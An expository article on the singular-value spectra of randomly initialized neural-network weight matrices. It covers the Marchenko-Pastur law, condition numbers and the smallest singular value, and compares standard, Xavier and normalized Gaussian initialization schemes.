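# Singular-value spectra of randomly initialized weight matrices and their effect on neural network training

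## What singular values say about a layer

Weight initialization sets a neural network's starting numbers before training adjusts them. Most of these numbers are in rectangular tables called weight matrices, which programs normally fill at random. A matrix turns one list of numbers into another and stretches it more in some directions than in others. The stretching factors are the matrix's singular values, and the full set of them is its spectrum. When the matrix is large, the method used to generate the random numbers determines almost exactly how strong the stretching is and how much it varies between directions.

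Multiplying every weight by ten makes all the singular values ten times larger, and a bad choice of overall size can stop a deep network from learning. It is harder to tell whether the relative spread of the singular values also matters, partly because training moves the weights away from their initial values.

### Layers and training steps

A layer takes a list (a vector) $x$ of $n$ numbers and computes $y = Wx$, where the weight matrix $W$ has $m$ rows and $n$ columns. A nonlinearity then acts on each entry of $y$ separately. ReLU, the simplest common one, replaces negative entries with zero. Every entry of $W$ is a weight, and each row belongs to one neuron, which multiplies the $n$ inputs by the $n$ weights in its row and adds up the results. (Many layers also add a constant to each sum, the bias. It usually starts at zero and has no bearing on the spectrum.)

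Training needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on a batch of examples. The gradient contains the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight, which is how fast the loss changes as that weight increases. Lecture slides from Georgia Tech divide a training step into three parts. The forward pass runs the batch through the layers and computes the loss, the backward pass computes the gradient, and the update changes each weight $w_i$ to $w_i - \alpha\,\partial L/\partial w_i$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. A small learning rate slows progress, while a large one can overshoot and raise the loss.

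### The singular value decomposition

Every matrix $W$ has a set of perpendicular input directions that stay perpendicular after multiplication by $W$, though some may shrink to nothing. In the singular value decomposition $W = USV^\top$, the columns of $V$ are these input directions, and the columns of $U$ are the matching output directions. $S$ is zero except on its diagonal, which holds the singular values from largest to smallest. When $W$ multiplies an input, $V^\top$ first rotates the input, possibly with a reflection, so that the special directions lie along the coordinate axes. $S$ then multiplies each coordinate by its singular value, and $U$ finally rotates the result into position. In two dimensions, $W$ turns a circle of radius 1 into an ellipse, and the singular values are the lengths of its half-axes.

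Here is a case with round numbers:

$$W=\begin{bmatrix}1.2&0.4\\1.1&1.2\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}0.6&-0.8\\0.8&0.6\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}2&0\\0&0.5\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}0.8&0.6\\-0.6&0.8\end{bmatrix}$$

The input $(0.8, 0.6)$ has length 1, and $W$ turns it into $(1.2, 1.6)$, which has length 2. The perpendicular input $(-0.6, 0.8)$ becomes $(-0.4, 0.3)$, which has length 0.5. Any other input of length 1 is a mixture of these two, and its output has a length between 0.5 and 2. For example, $(1, 0)$ becomes $(1.2, 1.1)$, which has length about 1.63. These lengths are hard to guess from the entries of $W$, which all lie between 0.4 and 1.2. The eigenvalues, about 1.86 and 0.54, do not give the largest and smallest lengths either, because they are the factors by which $W$ scales the directions it leaves unturned. A matrix that is not square has no eigenvalues.

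The extremes of the spectrum limit what the layer can do to any input. Let $c_1, \dots, c_n$ be the components of $x$ along the special input directions, and suppose that $W$ has at least as many rows as columns. Then $\|Wx\|^2 = s_1^2c_1^2 + \dots + s_n^2c_n^2$, where $\|\cdot\|$ is length and the $s_i$ are the singular values, and it follows that

$$s_{\min}\|x\| \le \|Wx\| \le s_{\max}\|x\|.$$

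Vershynin explains in *Introduction to the non-asymptotic analysis of random matrices* (2012) that the same bounds hold for the difference between two inputs, so the matrix multiplies the distance between two points by at least $s_{\min}$ and at most $s_{\max}$. This form is perhaps more useful for understanding learning. If $s_{\min}$ is tiny, the matrix maps two examples that differ only along the weakest direction to almost identical outputs, which later layers can hardly distinguish.

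A matrix with fewer rows than columns has no such lower bound. It has fewer outputs than inputs, so it has to send some inputs to zero, a limitation that Thinking Machines' *Modular Manifolds*, a research post from an AI company, also notes. The loss can be large. Shi, Wang and Li (2026), in *MeqMuon*, trained a language model in which one type of matrix takes 2,736 inputs to 1,024 outputs, and each of these erases at least 1,712 independent directions. Such a matrix still has 1,024 singular values if one counts as many as the shorter side, which is the usual convention for neural networks. The smallest of them limits the shrinking only for inputs that have no component in the erased directions. (Vershynin counts one singular value per column, so for these matrices Vershynin's $s_{\min}$ is simply zero.)

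The backward pass multiplies gradients by the transpose $W^\top$, which is $W$ with rows and columns exchanged. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $y$, the chain rule gives $W^\top g$ as the gradient with respect to $x$. The nonlinearity also multiplies each entry of the gradient by its slope, which for ReLU blocks the entries set to zero in the forward pass. Since $W^\top = VS^\top U^\top$, the transpose has the same singular values, with the input and output directions swapped. In the example, $W^\top$ turns $(0.6, 0.8)$ into $(1.6, 1.2)$, again a stretch by 2. If the layer nearly wipes out an input direction in the forward pass, it also nearly wipes out the gradient along the matching output direction in the backward pass, so the weights of earlier layers hardly learn from that part of the gradient.

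*Reparameterized LLM Training via Orthogonal Equivalence Transformation* (Qiu, Buchholz and colleagues, 2025) writes a layer as $y = W^\top x$, which puts neurons in the columns of $W$ instead of the rows. This convention does not affect the spectrum, because a matrix and its transpose have the same singular values.

### Scale and shape

A weight matrix in a language model has hundreds or thousands of singular values, so researchers mostly work with summaries. The spectral norm is the largest singular value, which is the most the matrix can stretch any input vector. According to Qiu and colleagues, researchers generally associate smaller spectral norms with better generalization (performance on new examples). The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. It is easy to compute because it also equals the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For the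 matrix above, both formulas give $\sqrt{4.25} \approx 2.06$. The condition number is the largest singular value divided by the smallest, which is 4 in that example.

These summaries make it possible to separate two properties of a spectrum. Its scale is the overall size of the singular values. Its shape is their relative spread, which stays the same when one multiplies the whole matrix by a number. Take $A$, a diagonal matrix with 1.4 and 0.2 on the diagonal, and $B$, the 2-by-2 identity matrix:

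| Matrix | Singular values | Spectral norm | Frobenius norm | Condition number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ | 1.4, 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.41 | 7 |
| $B$ | 1, 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 1 |
| $10A$ | 14, 2 | 14 | 14.1 | 7 |

$A$ and $10A$ differ only in scale. $A$ and $B$ have the same scale, as measured by the Frobenius norm, but their singular-value spectra have different shapes.

The Frobenius norm determines how much a layer scales signals on average. For an input of length 1 that points in a random direction, the mean squared length of $Wx$ is $\|W\|_F^2/n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs. This is exactly 1 for both $A$ and $B$, so measuring average signal strength would not distinguish them. But $B$ preserves the length of every input, while $A$ shrinks inputs along one direction to a fifth of their length and stretches those along another by 40 percent. Common initialization recipes set the variance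 of the random entries, which sets this average but leaves the shape of the spectrum to the random draw.

The condition number is a fairly crude measure of the spectrum's shape because it depends only on the largest and smallest singular values. A matrix with singular values 10, 1, 1 and 1 has the same condition number, 10, as a matrix with singular values 10, 10, 10 and 1, although the first has one unusually strong direction and the second has one unusually weak direction.

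### Why weights start random

Suppose every weight in a layer starts at the same value. The gradient for the weights of neuron $i$ is $\delta_i x^\top$, where $\delta_i$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to that neuron's sum $y_i$. Two neurons with equal incoming weights produce equal outputs. If the next layer also gives those outputs equal weights, then the neurons have equal $\delta_i$ and receive equal updates. They therefore remain identical at every later step, and a layer of 256 such neurons computes only one distinct output.

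*Numerical Stability and Initialization*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, checks this argument on a layer with 20 inputs and 16 neurons. With constant weights, the largest difference between the gradients of two neurons was 0.00. With random weights of the same typical size, it was between 0.09 and 0.21, depending on which of four software frameworks ran the code. The spectrum shows the same failure. The chapter's constant matrix, with $\sqrt{2/20} \approx 0.316$ in every entry, has one singular value of about 5.66 and fifteen that are zero. The random matrix has roughly the same Frobenius norm, but it is spread over all sixteen singular values.

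The argument requires only that the neurons differ, and this can be achieved without randomness, for example by using the rows of the identity matrix as weights. Random draws are an easy way to make thousands of neurons distinct without anyone having to decide what each should initially detect.

An experiment in the same chapter isolates the effect of the random numbers' scale. The network had ten hidden layers (the layers between input and output) of 256 neurons each and was trained to sort pictures of clothing into ten classes. When the weights started as Gaussian random numbers with standard deviation 0.01, accuracy after ten passes through the data was 10 percent, no better than guessing. With a standard deviation matched to the size of each layer, about 0.088 between hidden layers, accuracy reached 85 to 87 percent. The two starts differ only by a constant factor in each random matrix,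 so the shapes of their spectra are statistically the same and scale alone made the difference. The chapter also describes what happens when the scale is too large. With a standard deviation of 1, a single update changes the weights so much that the next forward pass overflows. A moderate error in each layer's scale does this much damage because each layer acts on the output of the one before, so the errors compound.

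This reasoning applies only to the network before training, as Dive into Deep Learning points out. Once training changes the weights, the initialization no longer keeps signals at a reasonable size, and very deep networks rely on components that act throughout training.

### Transformers and optimizers

Many of the experiments on spectra use transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks. In each block, attention lets each token's vector take in information from the other tokens' vectors. A small network of ordinary layers, the MLP, then processes each vector separately. *Tight Complexity of Muon under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) uses models whose vectors have $d$ entries, with $d \times d$ attention matrices and $4d \times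 d$ and $d \times 4d$ MLP matrices. Because these matrices are square, tall and flat, their spectra at random initialization differ.

Residual connections and normalization layers make a transformer less sensitive to the starting spectra of its weight matrices, so results from plain stacks of layers may not carry over to transformers. A residual connection adds a component's input to its output, giving $x + f(x)$, so a signal gets through even when the matrices inside $f$ shrink it severely. A normalization layer rescales a vector to a standard size; the common RMSNorm, for example, divides it by the root mean square of its entries. When such a layer directly follows a weight matrix, it cancels the matrix's overall scale but doesn't change how unevenly the matrix stretches different directions.

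The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. AdamW keeps running averages of the gradient and its square, and divides the average gradient by the square root of the average square, entry by entry. It also applies weight decay, which multiplies all weights by a number slightly below 1 at each step. By itself, the decay shrinks every singular value by the same proportion, so it changes the spectrum's scale but not its shape.

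Muon works on whole matrices instead. It accumulates gradients in a momentum matrix with decomposition $P\Sigma Q^\top$ and uses $PQ^\top$ as the update. *Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer* (2026) describes this as preserving the singular directions and discarding the singular values. Exact decompositions would be slow, so programs typically run five rounds of a faster approximation, which brings the singular values near 1 without making them exactly equal. Shi and colleagues note that Muon handles only the matrices in hidden layers and leaves the rest, such as the table of token vectors, to AdamW. Muon evens out the spectrum of each update, but the spectrum of the weights can remain quite uneven.

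Before 2025, most practitioners would have named Adam, which AdamW is based on, as their optimizer, according to *Isotropic Curvature Model for Understanding Deep Learning Optimization* (2025). Muon appeared in December 2024 and was soon used to train very large models. DeepSeek (2026) lists Muon and a modified residual connection meant to keep signals stable among the innovations of DeepSeek V4, whose larger version has 1.6 trillion parameters.

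Researchers compare trained language models on text from outside the training data. The validation loss is the average of $-\ln p$ over the tokens of that text, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is $e$ raised to that loss, and lower is better. A perplexity of 16 corresponds to the uncertainty of an even choice among 16 tokens.

Shi and colleagues trained a 350-million-parameter model of the Llama family to a perplexity of 17.02 with AdamW and 16.04 with Muon. Small gaps in loss look larger as perplexities, and this one is about 0.06 in validation loss. The batch size and the amount of text imply roughly 14,000 training steps, so the final perplexity was measured long after the weights had their initial spectrum. Perplexities are also comparable only when the models divide the same text into the same tokens. SmolLM2, a model of similar size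 from another family, scored 18.46 with AdamW in the same study, but it uses a different tokenizer, so the gap does not show which model is better.

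## The singular values of a random Gaussian matrix

When the entries of a large weight matrix are drawn independently from one Gaussian distribution, its spectrum varies little from one draw to the next. Two such matrices with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns have completely different entries, but plotting each matrix's singular values in order of size gives two nearly identical curves. The Marchenko-Pastur law describes the shape of these curves.

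### The Marchenko-Pastur law

Let $W$ have $d$ rows and $n$ columns, with independent entries of mean 0 and variance $s^2$. The letter $s$ without a subscript is the standard deviation of one entry, while $s_{\min}$ and $s_{\max}$ remain the smallest and largest singular values. Let $p$ be the shorter side, which is also the number of singular values. Nearly all of them lie between two edges,

$$a = s\,|\sqrt n-\sqrt d|, \qquad b = s\,(\sqrt n+\sqrt d),$$

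and between those edges their density at the value $u$ is

$$f(u)=\frac{\sqrt{(b^2-u^2)(u^2-a^2)}}{\pi s^2 p\,u}.$$

The area under $f$ between two points is the fraction of the $p$ singular values that lie between them. The law becomes exact in the limit as both dimensions of the matrix grow while their ratio stays fixed. Mathematicians usually state it for the squares of the singular values, which are the eigenvalues of $W^\top W$ or $WW^\top$, whichever is smaller. *Non-asymptotic theory of random matrices* (Rudelson and Vershynin, 2010) gives it in that form, and substituting $x = u^2$ gives the density above.

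The spectrum's edges can help in choosing initial weights for which a model is well defined. In *Stochastic weight matrix dynamics during learning and Dyson Brownian motion*, Aarts, Lucini and Park (2024) train a restricted Boltzmann machine, a two-layer network that models a probability distribution. Their model is well defined only if every squared singular value of the weight matrix stays below a fixed limit. If the variance of the entries is one over the matrix's larger dimension, the upper edge of the squared singular values is at most 4 for any matrix shape, so the model is well defined at initialization if the limit is above 4.

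To separate scale from shape, let $q$ be the longer side and $r = p/q$. The edges are then $s\sqrt q\,(1\pm\sqrt r)$. The factor $s\sqrt q$ is the root mean square of the singular values, so it sets the scale, and the initialization schemes in the next section differ mainly in how they choose it. Everything else depends on $r$. In particular, $s$ and the absolute size of the matrix cancel out of the condition number:

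$$\frac{b}{a}=\frac{1+\sqrt r}{1-\sqrt r}.$$

The following values are for matrices whose singular values have a root mean square of 1.

| Longer side ÷ shorter side | Lower edge | Upper edge | Condition number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.2 |
| 16 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 1.71 | 5.8 |
| 1.1 | 0.05 | 1.95 | 42 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | no finite limit |

If a transformer's tall and flat MLP matrices have Gaussian entries and one side is four times the other, they start with a condition number near 3, whether the shorter side is 500 or 10,000. Long, thin random matrices stretch every direction by nearly the same factor, which Vershynin uses as a guiding principle.

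### Why independent entries give unequal singular values

The singular values of a tall matrix are all equal only if its columns are perpendicular and have the same length. Independent random columns come close to this. With 4,000 rows and 1,000 columns, the angle between two columns is typically within about one degree of a right angle, and the column lengths differ by around one percent. But there are 499,500 pairs of columns, and some inputs combine the columns in a way that makes their small overlaps add up.

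The matrix $W^\top W$, whose entries are the dot products of the columns of $W$, gives an estimate of the total effect. Its diagonal entries, the squared column lengths, are close to $s^2d$. Each off-diagonal entry has mean 0 and a typical size of $s^2\sqrt d$, smaller by a factor of $\sqrt d$. According to the semicircle law, which Rudelson and Vershynin also state, a symmetric $n$-by-$n$ matrix of independent random numbers of typical size 1 has eigenvalues from about $-2\sqrt n$ to $2\sqrt n$. If the overlaps behaved like such numbers, they would move the squared singular values up or down from $s^2d$ by up to $2s^2\sqrt{dn}$, a relative change of $2\sqrt{n/d}$. The exact edges of the squared singular values are $s^2d\,(1\pm 2\sqrt r + r)$ with $r = n/d$. The estimate misses only the last term, because the overlaps are not fully independent of each other. The edges depend on the ratio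 of the sides because more rows make each overlap relatively weaker, while more columns allow more overlaps to add up for a single input.

Vershynin's proof of the upper edge gives another way to see this. The largest singular value is the maximum of $v\cdot Wu$ over all inputs $u$ and output directions $v$ of length 1. For $s = 1$, the proof compares this with a simpler random quantity, $g\cdot u + h\cdot v$, where $g$ and $h$ are vectors of $n$ and $d$ independent Gaussian numbers. When $u$ and $v$ change, the simpler quantity varies at least as much as $v\cdot Wu$, so by Slepian's inequality its maximum is at least as large on average. The best $u$ points along $g$ and the best $v$ along $h$, which gives a maximum of $\|g\|+\|h\|$, on average at most $\sqrt n+\sqrt d$. The $\sqrt n$ comes from the freedom to choose the input after seeing the matrix, and the $\sqrt d$ from the same freedom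 for the output direction.

Neighboring singular values are also rarely very close together. For a 2-by-2 matrix to have equal singular values, its columns must be perpendicular and equally long, which are two separate conditions. The chance of a gap smaller than $\delta$ is therefore proportional to $\delta^2$ instead of $\delta$ when $\delta$ is small. The exact joint density of the squared singular values of a square Gaussian matrix contains a factor $|\lambda_i-\lambda_j|$ for every pair, which is zero when the two coincide. Physicists call this eigenvalue repulsion, and Aarts and colleagues note that it arises from changing variables from the entries of a matrix to its eigenvalues. Repulsion makes the singular values of one matrix more evenly spaced than independent draws from $f$, which is partly why a single large matrix follows the limiting curve so closely.

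### Square matrices

When $d = n$, the lower edge is zero and the density becomes

$$f(u)=\frac{\sqrt{4s^2n-u^2}}{\pi s^2 n}, \qquad 0\le u\le 2s\sqrt n,$$

whose graph is a quarter circle, apart from the scaling of the axes. It is highest at zero, so very weak directions are common.

For $n = 1000$ and $s^2 = 1/1000$, the density is $\sqrt{4-u^2}/\pi$ on the interval from 0 to 2, and the largest singular value is close to 2. The density near zero is about 0.64, so about 64 of the 1,000 singular values are below 0.1. The matrix shrinks inputs along the corresponding directions to less than a tenth of their length. Half of the singular values are below 0.81, but the mean of their squares is 1, so the average signal strength does not reveal this shrinkage.

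The law's lower edge of zero does not give the size of the smallest singular value in a finite matrix. That size is of order $s/\sqrt n$, or 0.001 in this example. Rudelson and Vershynin trace the question to von Neumann and Goldstine, who used random matrices to test numerical methods for solving linear equations and predicted this order from heuristics and experiments. Edelman later found the limiting distribution for Gaussian entries:

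$$P\!\left(s_{\min}\le \varepsilon\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n}\right)\to 1-e^{-\varepsilon-\varepsilon^2/2}.$$

For $n = 1000$, the smallest singular value has a median of about 0.0005. It is below 0.0001 in about 10 percent of draws and above 0.002 in about 2 percent, so 0.001 is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

The first 999 columns span all but one direction of the 1,000-dimensional output space. The last column has a full length of about $s\sqrt n$, but its component along the remaining direction is a single random number of typical size $s$. An input with entries of about $1/\sqrt n$ can combine the columns so that everything except this component cancels, leaving an output of length about $s/\sqrt n$. With twice as many rows as columns, the other columns would leave $n+1$ directions free, and no such cancellation would be possible.

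Dividing the largest singular value, about $2s\sqrt n$, by the smallest gives a condition number of order $n$, again independent of $s$. The median condition number is about 3,700 for $n = 1000$ and about 15,000 for $n = 4000$. The square attention matrices of a wide transformer can therefore start with condition numbers in the thousands, while the MLP matrices next to them start near 3.

Individual draws can have much larger condition numbers. Azaïs and Wschebor (2004), in *Upper and Lower Bounds for the Tails of the Distribution*, proved that the probability of a condition number above $nx$ falls only in proportion to $1/x$. By Edelman's formula, the chance of a value above 100,000 is about 2 percent for $n = 1000$. The tail is so heavy that the average condition number is infinite, so researchers average its logarithm instead. *Condition Numbers of Gaussian Random Matrices* shows that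 for a square matrix of any finite size, the average natural logarithm is less than $\ln n + 2.258$, which corresponds to a typical condition number below $9.6n$.

Adding ten rows to the 1,000-by-1,000 matrix makes the smallest singular value about ten times larger and brings the condition number down to a few hundred. The same work shows that if the sides differ by $k$, the tail falls at least as fast as $1/x^{k+1}$. Rudelson and Vershynin cover both tall and square matrices with a small correction to the lower edge, which becomes $s(\sqrt d-\sqrt{n-1})$ for $d \ge n$. The correction hardly changes the value for a tall matrix, and for a square one it gives about $s/(2\sqrt n)$, close to the median above.

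### Entries that are not Gaussian

Many programs draw initial weights from a uniform distribution instead. Numbers spread evenly between $-\sqrt3\,s$ and $\sqrt3\,s$ have variance $s^2$, and a large matrix of them has the same limiting spectrum as a Gaussian one, so its singular values are just as unequal. The Marchenko-Pastur law holds for independent entries of any distribution with mean 0 and variance $s^2$, a property mathematicians call universality. The reason resembles the central limit theorem. Every dot product between two columns is a sum of many independent numbers, and such a sum looks Gaussian whatever the distribution of each number.

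Universality is less obvious for the smallest singular value, which depends on a delicate cancellation. Tao and Vu (2009), in *Random Matrices*, proved that it still holds if extremely large entries are rare enough. They also compared 100-by-100 Gaussian matrices with matrices whose entries were $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. With 1,000 matrices of each kind, the distributions of the smallest singular value were already close, and with 150,000 matrices the two curves overlapped completely. The proof uses the inverse matrix, whose largest singular value is $1/s_{\min}$. That value can be estimated from a small sample of the inverse's rows, which reduces the calculation to projecting the columns of the original matrix onto a low-dimensional space. Each projected coordinate is nearly Gaussian because it is a weighted sum of many entries.

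*On the Spielman-Teng Conjecture* (Sah, Sahasrabudhe and Sawhney, 2024) extends the agreement to exponentially rare events. For any bounded distribution of entries, the probability of an unusually small $s_{\min}$ matches the Gaussian probability up to a factor that approaches 1, plus an exponentially small term. The extra term is needed because a matrix of $\pm1$ entries can be exactly singular, for instance when two rows are equal. The probability of a singular matrix is roughly $2^{-n}$, negligible for a layer of ordinary width.

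If large entries are so common that the fourth moment (the average fourth power of an entry) is infinite, the largest singular value can lie far above the upper edge. A nonzero mean has a more drastic effect because it adds a constant matrix, which has only one nonzero singular value, to a random matrix with mean zero. For example, numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 have mean 0.5, and a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix of them has one singular value near 500, while the rest are below about 18.

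### How close finite matrices come to the limit

For Gaussian entries there is a guarantee at every size. Vershynin shows that the average of $s_{\max}$ is never above the upper edge and the average of $s_{\min}$ is never below the lower one, so finite matrices are on average slightly less spread out than the limit. Moreover, for any $t \ge 0$,

$$s(\sqrt q-\sqrt p-t)\;\le\; s_{\min}\;\le\; s_{\max}\;\le\; s(\sqrt q+\sqrt p+t)$$

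with probability at least $1-2e^{-t^2/2}$. The second result follows from the first because the extreme singular values are not very sensitive to the entries. A change to the matrix with Frobenius norm $\epsilon$ moves each of them by at most $\epsilon$, and a function of Gaussian numbers with this property rarely strays far from its average.

The margin $t$ does not need to grow with the matrix, while the edges do, so the relative error shrinks. Take a 4,096-by-1,024 matrix with $s = 1/64$, whose edges are 0.5 and 1.5. With $t = 4$, all its singular values lie between 0.44 and 1.56 with at least 99.9 percent probability. A 64-by-16 matrix with $s = 1/8$ has the same edges, but the same $t$ guarantees only a range from 0 to 2, which gives no useful lower bound on the smallest singular value. For square matrices of any size, the lower bound is zero or negative, so the separate results for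 $s_{\min}$ are needed.

Typical deviations are much smaller than this bound. The largest singular value fluctuates according to the Tracy-Widom law, a lopsided bell curve. In the 1,000-by-1,000 example, its average is about 1.992 and its standard deviation about 0.008, whereas the inequality with $t = 4$ gives an upper limit of 2.13. For uniform entries, Vershynin proves a bound of the same form but with unspecified constants, so it shows how the error depends on matrix size but can't be used to calculate a limit for a particular layer.

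### Directions of the singular vectors

The singular vectors of a Gaussian matrix $W$ (the columns of $U$ and $V$ in its decomposition) point in uniformly random directions. This follows from a calculation by Qiu and colleagues, who multiply $W$ on the left and right by fixed rotations $R$ and $P$. Every entry of $RWP$ is a weighted sum of Gaussian numbers, so the entries are jointly Gaussian. They still have variance $s^2$ and zero covariance, so $RWP$ has exactly the same distribution as $W$. But the rotations turn all the singular vectors, so if some directions had been more likely than others, the distribution would have changed. The argument fails for uniform or $\pm1$ entries because rotating such a matrix changes the distribution of its entries.

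A random matrix rarely stretches or shrinks a fixed input by as much as its extreme singular values allow. Its singular directions are random, so an input chosen before the matrix is drawn has only a small component along each one, and its stretch is an average over the whole spectrum. In the square example with $n = 1000$, the singular values range from about 0.0005 to 2, but an input of length 1 produces an output with a length between 0.95 and 1.05 in about 97 percent of draws. A single layer preserves the length of the difference between two fixed inputs equally well. The risk of severe shrinkage is greater for a large set of inputs that differ in many directions, because some of those differences can lie mostly along directions with small singular values, and it grows when many layers act in succession.

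## Standard, Xavier and normalized Gaussian initialization compared

When a scheme draws weights independently from a Gaussian, the only number to choose is the standard deviation $s$, which sets the scale of the singular-value spectrum but not its shape. Standard initialization uses the same $s$ for every layer, while Xavier initialization calculates it from the layer's dimensions. Normalized Gaussian initialization rescales each neuron's weights after drawing them, which is almost equivalent to choosing a particular $s$ when the layer is large.

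### How each scheme sets the scale

Standard initialization draws every weight from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and a fixed standard deviation, commonly 0.02. Weights therefore start at the same typical size in a layer with 500 inputs as in one with 10,000. Qiu and colleagues describe this method as the default for Llama models.

Xavier initialization takes its name from Xavier Glorot, who proposed it with Yoshua Bengio in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks* (2010). They wanted signals to keep their size in the forward pass and gradients to keep theirs in the backward pass. Take a layer with $n_{\text{in}}$ inputs and $n_{\text{out}}$ outputs, whose weights are independent with mean 0 and variance $s^2$. Each output $y_i=\sum_j W_{ij}x_j$ has $n_{\text{in}}$ terms. When one averages $y_i^2$ over the random weights, the products of different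 terms vanish, which leaves

$$\mathbb E[y_i^2]=s^2\sum_j x_j^2=n_{\text{in}}s^2\cdot\text{(mean square of the inputs)}.$$

The outputs are as large as the inputs on average if $n_{\text{in}}s^2=1$. In the backward pass, the gradient with respect to input $x_j$ is $\sum_i W_{ij}g_i$, where $g_i$ is the gradient with respect to $y_i$. This sum has $n_{\text{out}}$ terms. If the $g_i$ are roughly independent of the weights, the same calculation gives the condition $n_{\text{out}}s^2=1$. Only a square matrix can satisfy both conditions, so Glorot and Bengio compromised by setting the average of $n_{\text{in}}s^2$ and $n_{\text{out}}s^2$ to 1:

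$$s^2=\frac{2}{n_{\text{in}}+n_{\text{out}}}.$$

Their own version draws weights uniformly between $-\sqrt{6/(n_{\text{in}}+n_{\text{out}})}$ and $\sqrt{6/(n_{\text{in}}+n_{\text{out}})}$, which gives the same variance. Qiu and colleagues use Gaussian weights instead.

In a rectangular layer, Xavier initialization preserves neither the mean square of the signals nor that of the gradients. A layer that takes 512 inputs to 1,376 outputs multiplies the first by 0.54 and the second by 1.46, and a layer from 1,376 back to 512 swaps these factors. Together the two layers multiply both quantities by 0.79, so the errors mostly cancel in an MLP that widens and then narrows.

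The derivation ignores the nonlinearity. This is reasonable for a function like tanh, which hardly changes small inputs, but ReLU sets about half of its inputs to zero and so halves their mean square. In *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015), Kaiming He and colleagues compensated by doubling the forward variance to $2/n_{\text{in}}$. This method, called He initialization, does not depend on the number of outputs. PyTorch, the most common neural network framework, uses a smaller variance for linear layers by default. It draws each weight uniformly between $-1/\sqrt{n_{\text{in}}}$ and $1/\sqrt{n_{\text{in}}}$, which gives a variance of $1/(3n_{\text{in}})$, so a layer's outputs start at about 58 percent of the size of its inputs.

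Normalized Gaussian initialization draws Gaussian weights and then divides each neuron's weight vector by its length, so the standard deviation of the original draw has no effect. Since the squares of a neuron's $n_{\text{in}}$ weights add up to 1, a typical weight has size $1/\sqrt{n_{\text{in}}}$, which satisfies the forward condition without accounting for the backward one. Apart from fixing each vector's length exactly, this is the same as LeCun initialization, a scheme from the 1990s that uses independent weights with variance $1/n_{\text{in}}$.

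Standard, Xavier and normalized Gaussian initialization all give the weights of a 2,500 × 2,500 matrix a standard deviation of 0.02, but their scales differ for other matrix sizes.

### A 512-by-1,376 matrix

Qiu and colleagues plot the singular values of a 512-by-1,376 matrix under each scheme. The square roots of the two dimensions are 22.63 and 37.09. Multiplying their sum and difference by $s$, the standard deviation of the entries, gives the limiting edges, so the largest singular value is close to $59.72\,s$ and the smallest is close to $14.47\,s$.

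The normalized scheme also depends on whether the neurons are the columns or the rows of the matrix. Qiu and colleagues write them as columns, which gives 1,376 neurons with 512 weights each. PyTorch stores them as rows, which gives 512 neurons with 1,376 weights each. The table shows both cases.

| Scheme | $s$ | Largest singular value | Smallest singular value | Root-mean-square singular value | Frobenius norm | Condition number |
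|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0200 | 1.19 | 0.29 | 0.74 | 16.8 | 4.13 |
| Xavier | 0.0325 | 1.94 | 0.47 | 1.21 | 27.3 | 4.13 |
| Normalized, 512 weights per neuron | 0.0442 | 2.64 | 0.64 | 1.64 | 37.1 | 4.13 |
| Normalized, 1,376 weights per neuron | 0.0270 | 1.61 | 0.39 | 1.00 | 22.6 | 4.13 |

Multiplying a standard-initialized matrix by 1.63 gives it exactly the same distribution as a Xavier-initialized one. If two networks of the same design train differently from these two initializations, the cause must be scale or chance. The normalized Gaussian scheme is also very nearly a rescaled version of the other two, so comparing the three cannot show whether the shape of the spectrum matters. Testing that requires a scheme whose spectrum has a different shape, such as a uniform one.

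POET, the training method of Qiu and colleagues, keeps the initial singular values throughout training. It reached a lower perplexity with normalized Gaussian initialization than with standard or Xavier initialization, most likely because POET can't correct a scale that starts too small. A low spectral norm doesn't explain the improvement, since with 512 weights per neuron, the largest singular value under normalized initialization is more than twice that under standard initialization. Qiu and colleagues nevertheless motivate their method partly by the link between small spectral norms and good generalization.

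### Why normalizing the neurons hardly changes the shape

The length of a vector of $k$ independent Gaussian numbers varies by about $1/\sqrt{2k}$ of its average, which is 3.1 percent for 512 entries and 1.9 percent for 1,376. Normalization divides each neuron's weight vector by its own length. Because these lengths are almost equal, this is close to dividing the whole matrix by one number, which would not change the shape of its singular-value spectrum.

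The remaining 3 percent variation in neuron length mostly cancels, because each singular direction combines hundreds of neurons, some of which normalization has made slightly longer and others slightly shorter. To leading order, equalizing the lengths moves each edge of the 512-by-1,376 spectrum inward by only about 0.1 percent, less than the typical variation between draws. Normalization would matter more in a tiny layer, such as one with eight inputs, where the neurons' lengths would vary by about 25 percent.

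Normalizing each neuron's weight vector fixes the Frobenius norm at exactly the square root of the number of neurons. But it does not make the vectors perpendicular, and their overlaps spread the singular values. Ji, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2026), in *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers*, prefer orthogonal matrices because they avoid the fluctuations in row lengths and singular values found in Gaussian ones. Normalization removes only the fluctuations in row lengths.

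Qiu and colleagues also prove bounds on the normalized spectrum. Let $\tilde W$ be a matrix of Gaussian numbers with variance 1, with $n$ neurons as columns and $d$ weights per neuron, and let $\ell_i$ be the length of column $i$. The normalized matrix is $W=\tilde WQ$, where $Q$ is diagonal with entries $1/\ell_i$. Multiplying by $Q$ can raise the largest singular value by at most the factor $\max_i 1/\ell_i$, and it leaves the smallest at no less than $\min_i 1/\ell_i$ times its old value. Combined with the known edges for $\tilde W$, this gives for large matrices

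$$s_{\max}(W)\le(\sqrt d+\sqrt n)\max_i\frac1{\ell_i},\qquad s_{\min}(W)\ge(\sqrt d-\sqrt n)\min_i\frac1{\ell_i}.$$

As $d$ grows with $\lambda=n/d$ fixed, every $\ell_i/\sqrt d$ approaches 1, and the bounds approach $1+\sqrt\lambda$ and $1-\sqrt\lambda$.

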